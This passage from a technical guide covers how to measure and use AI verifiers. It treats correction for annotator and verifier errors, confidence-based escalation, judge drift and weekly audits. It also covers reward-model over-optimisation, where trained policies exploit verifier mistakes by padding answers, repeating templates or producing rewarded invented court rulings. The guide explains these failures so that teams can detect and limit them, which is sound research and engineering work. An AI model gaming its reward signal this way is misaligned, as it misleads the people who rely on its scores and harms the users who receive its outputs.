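Choi and colleagues also tested a way to save labels without a verifier. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and combined the results. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The method works as long as the model's confidence is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones, even if it isn't accurate.

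### When the human labels contain errors

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Choi and colleagues analyze the case where human labels can be wrong. Suppose 30% of the answers are good, and annotators accept 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They then accept 0.285 + 0.07 = 35.5% of all answers. Collecting more labels makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 30%.

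The annotators' mistakes also distort the verifier's measured accuracy. If the verifier's mistakes are independent of theirs, its sensitivity appears to be 0.76 instead of 0.90, and its specificity 0.78 instead of 0.80. Putting those figures into the correction formula gives 35.5% again. Both the formula and prediction-powered inference estimate what these annotators would have said about every answer.

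If the team knows the annotators' own error rates, it can correct their labels as it corrects the verifier's:

(0.355 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.30

To learn those error rates, the team needs a smaller set of answers with more trustworthy labels, for example from a housing lawyer. Estimating the rates from this set adds a good deal of uncertainty. With 500 ordinary labels, the margin is 4.9 points if the error rates are known perfectly, but 7.1 points if the team estimates them from 100 good and 100 bad answers marked by the lawyer. At that stage, having the lawyer mark more answers would help more than adding annotators.

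The team can't correct for human errors if it has only one label per answer and no trusted set. Even with a trusted set, it can estimate the verifier's real sensitivity from ordinary labels only if the verifier and the annotators make independent mistakes. A verifier trained on those annotators' choices probably makes some of the same mistakes they do.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

A team cannot tell from a corrected average which verdicts were wrong. To decide about single outputs, it can accept the verifier's high-confidence verdicts and escalate the rest to a person or a stronger model. The confidence threshold needs to be high enough that few of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

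Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at a rate the user sets in advance. Suppose a team wants 90% agreement and has 500 calibration items with human labels:

1. Start with a very high threshold and count how many items the verifier judges with at least that confidence, and how often it disagrees with people on them.
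2. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, high enough that chance would produce so few disagreements no more than 10% of the time if the true rate were above it.
3. If this limit is 10% or less, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop when the limit exceeds 10%, and use the last threshold that passed.

At one threshold, the verifier might judge 200 of the 500 items and disagree with people on 12. The observed disagreement is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so this threshold passes. At a lower threshold, it might judge 300 items and disagree on 24. The observed rate of 8% still looks acceptable, but the upper limit is about 10.4%, so this threshold fails and the search keeps the first one. The verifier would then decide about 40% of new items and leave the other 60% to people.

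The safety margin greatly improves the chance of reaching the target agreement. On summaries of Reddit posts, Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different calibration samples and a target of 90% agreement. Their method reached the target in 90.8% of the runs and accepted verdicts on 55.7% of the items. When they chose the threshold for GPT-4 by its observed agreement alone, they reached the target in only 47.5% of the runs.

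They also needed a better measure of confidence, because GPT-4's own probabilities greatly overstated how often people would agree with it. They showed the model examples of one annotator's choices and asked for a verdict. They did this for five annotators and averaged the probabilities, so confidence was low when different annotators' examples led to different verdicts. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points. The models are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model supplies the verdicts.

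The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration items. The search also relies on disagreement generally rising as the threshold falls. In experiments where Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, the method still reached its target more than 90% of the time, but the proof does not cover this case.

The promised rate is an average over all accepted verdicts. If 85% of them concern deposits, with 96% agreement, and 15% concern evictions, with 60% agreement, the overall rate is 90.6%, which meets the 90% target. The verifier would still be wrong about two in five of those eviction questions. Like the replacement tests, the guarantee doesn't show whether the mistakes are mostly bad answers passed or good ones rejected. A team can calibrate separately for each kind of question, and for passes and rejections,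 but each group then needs enough labels of its own.

Escalation leaves people with the harder cases. In Jung and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on items the models judged, but only 82% did so on items the models left unjudged. A single person's label is less reliable on escalated items, so the team may want two or three people to check each one. If the team also wants to measure the chatbot's average quality, it has to include these items, because otherwise it would be measuring the pass rate on the easier answers.

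### Escalating to a stronger model

Li and colleagues tested a system in which a cheap verifier, JEV, judged first and a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the uncertain cases. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the system kept JEV's choice if its average probability was at least 0.9. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra decided without seeing JEV's verdict. The researchers set the threshold using 96 other pairs before they looked at the results.

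| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |

On RewardBench, the combination was more accurate than either model because the two made different mistakes and JEV usually had low confidence when it was wrong. On the harder JudgeBench, JEV had low confidence on most pairs, so the saving was much smaller.

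A threshold that works on one kind of task may fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench compared with GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set it came from JudgeBench. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labelled items from the task itself, and requiring even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. In their simulations, this cut the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

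They then tried the stricter rule on 570 pairs from two new tasks where JEV was weak. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 and escalated 74% of the pairs. JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. The combined system was right 90.2% of the time, the same as GPT-6, at about three-quarters of the cost.

The method fails when the first verifier is confident and wrong. On general chatbot responses without any reference material, JEV agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels, yet its average confidence was 0.91. No confidence threshold would have helped, because confidence did not indicate which verdicts were right. Style caused a milder version of the problem. When the worse answer was written more elaborately, JEV was wrong on 26 of the 151 pairs where its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 7 of 136 when the styles matched.

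The second model also can't correct a mistake it shares with the verifier. GPT-6 made the same mistake on 15 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong. People may share fewer of a verifier's errors, but Li and colleagues didn't test escalation to people, and they scored most results against benchmark labels.

For the tenants' chatbot, how much work the verifier saves depends on the share of answers it escalates. If people checked all 500 answers a day at three minutes each, they would need 25 hours. If the verifier escalated 31% of them, as JEV did on the two benchmarks combined, they would need about 8 hours. At 74%, they would need 18.5 hours.

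The team can also set the threshold by cost. At $14 an hour, a three-minute check costs $0.70. If a wrong verdict costs $20 on average, and a person would catch the mistake, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong verdict exceeds 0.70 / 20 = 3.5%. This rule works only if the verifier's confidence figures match its real error rates, which the team has to confirm on its own labelled answers.

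If people check only the answers the verifier is uncertain about, they can't tell from those answers whether it has begun to make confident mistakes. The team also needs to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### When the evaluated models change

A verifier's error rates can change when the outputs it judges change, even if the verifier stays the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained three models as judges, each with three training methods, on solutions from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on solutions from newer models that solved 42–50%. The judges had to pick the right solution from pairs of one right and one wrong, regardless of their order.

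All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' solutions. Part of that drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. On the same test, judges trained on newer solutions beat the old judges by 0.3 to 7.6 points, which is a better measure of how outdated the old judges were. The gain was at most 2 points for judges trained only to imitate correct analyses, and at least 4 points for judges trained on comparisons of correct and incorrect analyses, with or without imitation.

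The retrained judges could mostly replace the old ones. On the older models' solutions, their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than the old judges'. Continuing to train an old judge on new solutions, instead of training a new one from scratch, also reduced the drop for all three models tested this way.

New questions were a bigger problem for the judges than new models. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on fresh solutions to questions from their training data and on questions they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. A verifier for the tenants' chatbot could therefore become less accurate after a change in housing law, even if the chatbot stayed the same. The study covered mathematics, though, and a verifier's accuracy may change differently over time when it judges preferences.

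A small change in the verifier's error rates is enough to distort a corrected average. Suppose specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.74 without the team noticing. A system with a true rate of 30% now gets an observed rate of 45.2%, and correcting this with the old figures gives 36%. The team would report a 6-point improvement that never happened. Training a chatbot against the verifier can cause larger changes in the error rates.

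### Weekly audits

Regular human checks can reveal such changes. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) summarises a post of 14 October 2026 in which Netflix describes how it monitored a judge. One model wrote short explanations of why a member might like a title, and the judge passed or rejected them. During the trial, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, too many for people to read. The writing model could revise a rejected explanation up to three times. If it still failed, the system showed no explanation, because Netflix reasoned that a bad one would damage trust while a missing one would only lose an opportunity.

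Each week, people regraded about 300 explanations that the system had shown, revised or discarded. The sample gave extra weight to new titles, where Netflix expected more drift. At least three people graded each explanation, and the majority grade counted as correct. Netflix then scored the judge and each rater against those grades. If the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the raters' average, the team revised the judge's rubric. A person had to approve the revision, and the old version stayed available in case the new one did worse.

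Comparing the judge with the raters allows for weeks with difficult items, when people also disagree more. But careless raters would also widen the permitted range. The comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage if each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If three annotators are each right 84% of the time, as in the earlier example, an equally accurate judge matches their majority on 79% of items, while each annotator matches it on 87%.

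A sample of 300 measures overall agreement fairly precisely. If the judge agrees with the majority on 90% of the items, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.034

or 3.4 points either way. This assumes a simple random sample, so it is only approximate for Netflix's. The difference between two weeks is less certain, by about 4.8 points either way, so a fall from 90% to 87% could easily be chance. Pooling four weeks narrows the margin to 1.7 points. Weekly audits of this size can therefore detect a sudden failure within days, but a slow decline may take a month or more to show.

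When the sample contains more of some verdicts than the full set does, the team has to weight the results. Suppose the tenants' verifier passes 3,000 answers in a week and rejects 500, and people recheck 200 of the passes and 100 of the rejections. They find 10 wrong passes and 20 wrong rejections. The raw agreement is 270 out of 300, or 90%, but the weighted figure is

(3,000 × 0.95 + 500 × 0.80) / 3,500 = 92.9%

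Checking extra rejections is still worthwhile, because a simple random sample would contain only about 43 of them.

FORSMILE reports that Netflix's weekly reviews also found faults that the agreement figures did not show. Some explanations satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective, such as "exciting". Others exaggerated the similarity between two titles, or met every criterion and still read like a string of keywords. The judge had followed its rubric in these cases, so the team changed the instructions for both the judge and the raters.

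The audit labels can also replace an ageing calibration sample. Two weeks of audits would give the tenants' chatbot team 600 labels, enough to re-estimate the pass rate with the weighted method, provided the calculation accounts for the extra rejections.

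## Using the verifier to select outputs or train a model

Teams measure a verifier's agreement with people on outputs that the policy produces without the verifier's influence. Best-of-n selection and training both favour the outputs the verifier scores highest. Some of those high scores are mistakes, so overrated outputs are more common among the favoured outputs than in the test set.

### How selection finds a verifier's mistakes

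Suppose a verifier scores answers from the tenants' chatbot, and each score equals the answer's true quality plus a random error. The errors average zero, quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The chatbot writes 16 answers to a question, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score is 2.5 points above the mean, but only 1.25 of those points are quality and the rest is error. A perfect verifier would pick an answer that is, on average, 1.77 points better than the mean.

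Errors of this kind waste some of the effort, but a higher score still means better quality on average. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 1,000 cites an invented court ruling, and the verifier scores those answers above all others. If 600 answers are used to check the verifier, there is a 55% chance that none of them cites an invented ruling, so the verifier's agreement with people may look unaffected. Best-of-16 selection would return an invented ruling 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would do so 63% of the time. In training, each invented ruling earns a high score, which makes the model more likely to produce others, so a rare fault can become common.

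### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimized against a verifier before the quality of its outputs falls. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" verifier with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained verifiers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They used these smaller verifiers for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold verifier.

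Its scores rose at first and later fell, along curves that fit these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. The divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability for an output divided by the original's. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain, and both depend on the verifier.

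For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so d is 1.35. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 1.35 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.35) = 0.90. The same calculation for other values of n gives the following.

| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
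| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. Sixteen answers give 90% of the possible improvement, and the remaining 10% takes another 131. Beyond that point, generating more answers makes the selected answer worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

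Larger verifiers had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same verifier, although its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at a given distance from the original policy. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

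The gold verifier's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment measured only how far the smaller verifiers departed from them. It couldn't show what happens when the labels are wrong, for example because annotators approved convincing but incorrect answers.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also applies to training without a separate verifier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as the independent standard. The 2022 formula fitted those choices with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

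Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

With little data, ln M is the smaller number, and moving the policy further adds risk without adding gain. The paper therefore recommends raising K in step with ln M. For best-of-n selection, K grows with ln n, so ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many answers per question.

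To test the rule, the researchers trained verifiers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest verifier with noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and ln M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. A straight line in M explained only 57%. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. A team also can't use the rule to find its safe limit in advance, because that limit depends on how much of the preference data is relevant to each new prompt. And the researchers only reweighted answers sampled from the original policy, so the policy could not learn new ways to fool the verifier.

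Developers see the same pattern in real training. Lambert describes runs that seem to be going well because the training score keeps rising, while other evaluations peak and then decline. The policy may have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

### Accurate verifiers that teach slowly

A verifier can also be a poor training signal even if it doesn't overrate any answers. Suppose it ranks four answers correctly but scores them 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. Best-of-n selection would work perfectly, because it needs only the order. But many training methods change the policy in proportion to the differences between scores, so the policy would learn almost nothing from these.

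Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the ranking is perfect, if the scores have low variance over the answers the policy is likely to write. Variance here is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

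They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several verifiers, using a stronger verifier, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. Some verifiers had learned from the policy's own outputs and others from an existing dataset of other models' outputs. They also made a perfectly accurate verifier with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the verifiers on a common scale before comparing them.

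| Verifier | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The verifier with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first two passes through the data, one imperfect verifier even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. The gold score's rise after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures come from a handful of verifiers, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they don't mean that accuracy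 is generally harmful. With longer training, the gains from imperfect verifiers levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Group relative policy optimisation divides each score by the group's standard deviation, so it would spread the four close scores back out. But if the small differences between them are mostly random error, it amplifies that error too.

Score variance also depends on the policy, because a verifier may give clearly different scores to one model's typical answers but almost identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public verifiers and found that the best verifier depended on the policy. The verifier that scored lowest on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the verifier's own score, but the gold score didn't rise to match because the verifier was inaccurate.

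### From verifier tests to people's votes

Most of this research uses another model as its final judge, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used people in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different verifier, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

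The nine verifiers each scored 16 answers per prompt for 8,000 prompts. DPO then trained the model to prefer the top-scoring answer over another of the 16. The best verifier raised the model's Arena rating from 1178 to 1216, but four of the nine, including one with 340 billion parameters, didn't change the rating by more than the margin of error.

The researchers compared these ratings with the verifiers' results on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines 16,038 human preferences with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Simple accuracy on individual human preferences predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. A verifier's ability to rank whole systems had almost no correlation with the rating of the policy it trained, so a team that chooses a verifier on that basis may get a weaker policy than it expects.

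A verifier's accuracy on its weakest prompt types predicted the result slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training. For the tenants' chatbot, a verifier that is 75% accurate on both deposits and evictions may be safer than one that is 90% accurate on deposits and 60% accurate on evictions.

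With only nine verifiers, though, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found it by comparing many measures. The verifiers also scored every answer before training began, so training couldn't teach the policy to exploit new verifier mistakes as it changed. Accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore probably mattered more here than it would in reinforcement learning.

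### More accurate judges, worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares reasoning verifiers with answer-only verifiers, which just name the better output. The verifiers judge new outputs that the policy keeps producing during training. The task is creative writing, where no program can check the result.

Their gold standard was again a model. They took 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treated the story with more votes as the better one, and trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict the better story without reasoning. It was right for 79% of new pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 models as verifiers on those labels. The answer-only verifiers learned to imitate the labels, while the reasoning verifiers learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict.

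At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning verifier agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used the verifiers to train policies with DPO. At each step, a policy wrote two stories per prompt, the verifier compared them in both orders, and the policy was trained on the pairs with a winner. Every ten steps, the gold model compared stories from the different stages and runs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings.

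The table shows how far the best rating reached with an answer-only verifier exceeded the best with a reasoning verifier of the same size.

| Policy size | Verifier size | Answer-only lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
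| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The gold model preferred the policy trained with the answer-only verifier in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, which means the gold model would prefer that policy's stories about 67% of the time. In five settings, the interval for the lead is entirely above zero. These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, so a second training run could give a different result.

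One run with a reasoning verifier clearly shows over-optimisation, which the verifier's rating alone would not have revealed. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own verifier rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the gold ratings, a story from step 460 would beat one from step 320 only about 15% of the time.

Training the verifier longer didn't always help either. A reasoning verifier that agreed with 79.2% of the gold labels produced a better policy than a later version that agreed with 82.3%. Larger verifiers were generally better, even when they were larger than the policy, though the 14-billion-parameter reasoning verifier did slightly worse than the 8-billion one.

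The experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of verifier also differed in training method. The gold model was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only verifiers. To check this, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the best policies in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%), which could easily be chance.

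No people judged the stories, and human readers might have objected to something the gold model missed. In the setting where both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. A judge given two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the verifier with the highest accuracy on fixed outputs can be the wrong one for training, but it is weak evidence that answer-only verifiers produce better writing.

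### How good does a training verifier have to be?

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked whether an expensive verifier is worth its price. They used questions on medicine, law and finance, each with a rubric that assigns points to each criterion. The verifier marks which criteria an answer meets. In the medical set, the reward is the points earned divided by the total positive points.

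Suppose a rubric for a housing question gives 10 points for the correct deadline, 5 for suggesting a letter, and −8 for citing a law that doesn't exist. An answer with the correct deadline and an invented law should get (10 − 8)/15 = 0.13. A verifier that misses the invented law gives it 10/15 = 0.67. A plain agreement rate treats all errors equally, even though an error on a heavily weighted criterion can change the reward greatly and an error on a minor one hardly changes it.

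The researchers screened 52 models as verifiers and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the policies by group relative policy optimisation, with no effective penalty for moving away from the original model. They used reference judgments from three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to measure the verifiers' accuracy and score the finished policies. The table shows results for some of the verifiers on the hard medical questions.

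| Training verifier | Agreement with references | 8B policy's score | 1.7B policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement identified the weakest verifier but didn't reliably rank the others. LFM2 24B was right about half the time, which is chance level, and the smallest policy trained with it collapsed, with its average response shrinking from 808 tokens to about one. Among the others, Qwen3 Next 80B did as well as GPT oss 20B for the largest policy, although its agreement was 16 points lower. Qwen3 8B had respectable agreement but made every policy worse than no training, and the researchers could not explain why.

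Requiring a fixed level of agreement, such as 90%, would also have led to poor choices. No verifier in the medical experiments reached 90%, although most of them roughly doubled the largest policy's score on the hard questions. In finance, GPT oss 120B just reached 90%, but the policy trained with it scored 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the policy trained with Qwen3 Next 80B, which agreed 81% of the time. A low bar can rule out verifiers close to chance, but choosing among the rest requires other evidence. This fits what Malik and colleagues found with RewardBench 2.

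Price was also a poor guide to choosing a verifier. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 graded answers, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. For a run with 96,000 answers, Gemma would cost about $43 and Opus about $12,800. Across the three fields, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 0.01 below the best policy in each comparison. However, the researchers picked this verifier after seeing the results. They also never trained a policy with any of the three reference models, so they did not show that a cheap verifier can match the most expensive ones.

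All these scores were again measured against verdicts from three language models, which all agreed on 81.5% of a sample of 454 criteria. Two rubric experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but with so few checks the true error rate could still be almost 6%. Plesner and colleagues also didn't repeat the runs under controlled conditions, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

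They also did not test directly whether the policies had learned to exploit the verifiers. In law and finance, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, regardless of which verifier was used for training. By the end, 35–96% of the answers in a run were cut off at the limit. Longer answers may have met more criteria because they were more complete or because they mentioned everything a rubric might include, and people would have to read them to tell which.

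### Safeguards during training

The main safeguard for best-of-n selection is to have people judge a sample of the selected answers at several values of n, such as 4, 16 and 64, and to stop increasing n when quality stops improving. The sample has to come from the selected answers, because a random sample of all the answers would contain too few of those the verifier overrates.

Training needs more checks because the policy itself changes. The team behind the tenants' chatbot could proceed as follows.

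1. **Run a small trial.** The team first rules out verifiers close to chance. It then has the chatbot write eight answers to each of 100 questions and checks how far each remaining verifier's scores spread within a question. If they barely differ, training will be slow. Next, the team trains a copy of the chatbot with each of the two or three best verifiers for about 20 updates. With eight answers to each of 64 questions per update, that takes 10,240 verdicts per verifier. The trial reveals verifiers that teach nothing and some that make the policy collapse, like LFM2 24B. It is too short to reveal slow over-optimisation, which appeared only after step 320 in one of Raychev and colleagues' runs.

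2. **Watch the outputs.** At every check, the team records the average length, the share of answers cut off at the limit, and the share with the same opening line. These figures cost almost nothing. They catch padding, collapse and repeated templates, which a verifier that compares two answers at a time can miss.

3. **Use an independent evaluator.** Every ten updates, a model from a different family scores the chatbot's answers to 200 fixed questions. It has no part in the training. The warning sign is a gap: the training verifier's score keeps rising while the evaluator's levels off or falls. A model with the same origins as the verifier might share its mistakes and rise along with it.

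4. **Collect fresh human labels on current outputs.** At a few points in the run, annotators compare 200 of the chatbot's current answers with answers from before training, without knowing which is which. At three minutes each, this takes ten hours and measures the share of wins to within about 7 points. It catches faults that fool both the verifier and the evaluator. The same labels show whether the verifier still agrees with people on what the chatbot now writes. As with the original labels, annotators need the relevant law beside them.

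5. **Stop early.** Before the run, the team decides what will end it, such as three evaluator scores in a row below the best so far. It saves the model regularly so that it can go back to the best version. This limits the damage once the gap between the two scores has appeared. People should compare the two or three highest-scoring versions before the team picks one, because choosing the maximum of many evaluator scores also favours the evaluator's mistakes.

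6. **Retrain the verifier.** If its agreement with people has dropped on current outputs, stopping isn't enough, because the next run would meet the same errors. The team adds the fresh comparisons to the training data, especially those where the verifier strongly preferred the answer people rejected, and then continues from the best saved version. Scores from the old and new verifiers have different zero points, so the team has to judge progress by the evaluator and the human labels.

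Gao and colleagues' formula roughly estimates how much retraining the verifier helps. If a team covers the same distance d in k rounds, with a new verifier for each, the final gold score is β × d × ln k higher than it would be with one round. Two rounds add 0.69 × β × d and four add 1.39 × β × d, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The formula assumes that every new verifier is as good as the first, which is true only if people keep supplying enough labels. Retraining also doesn't remove ordinary random errors, which reduce α and return with every new verifier.
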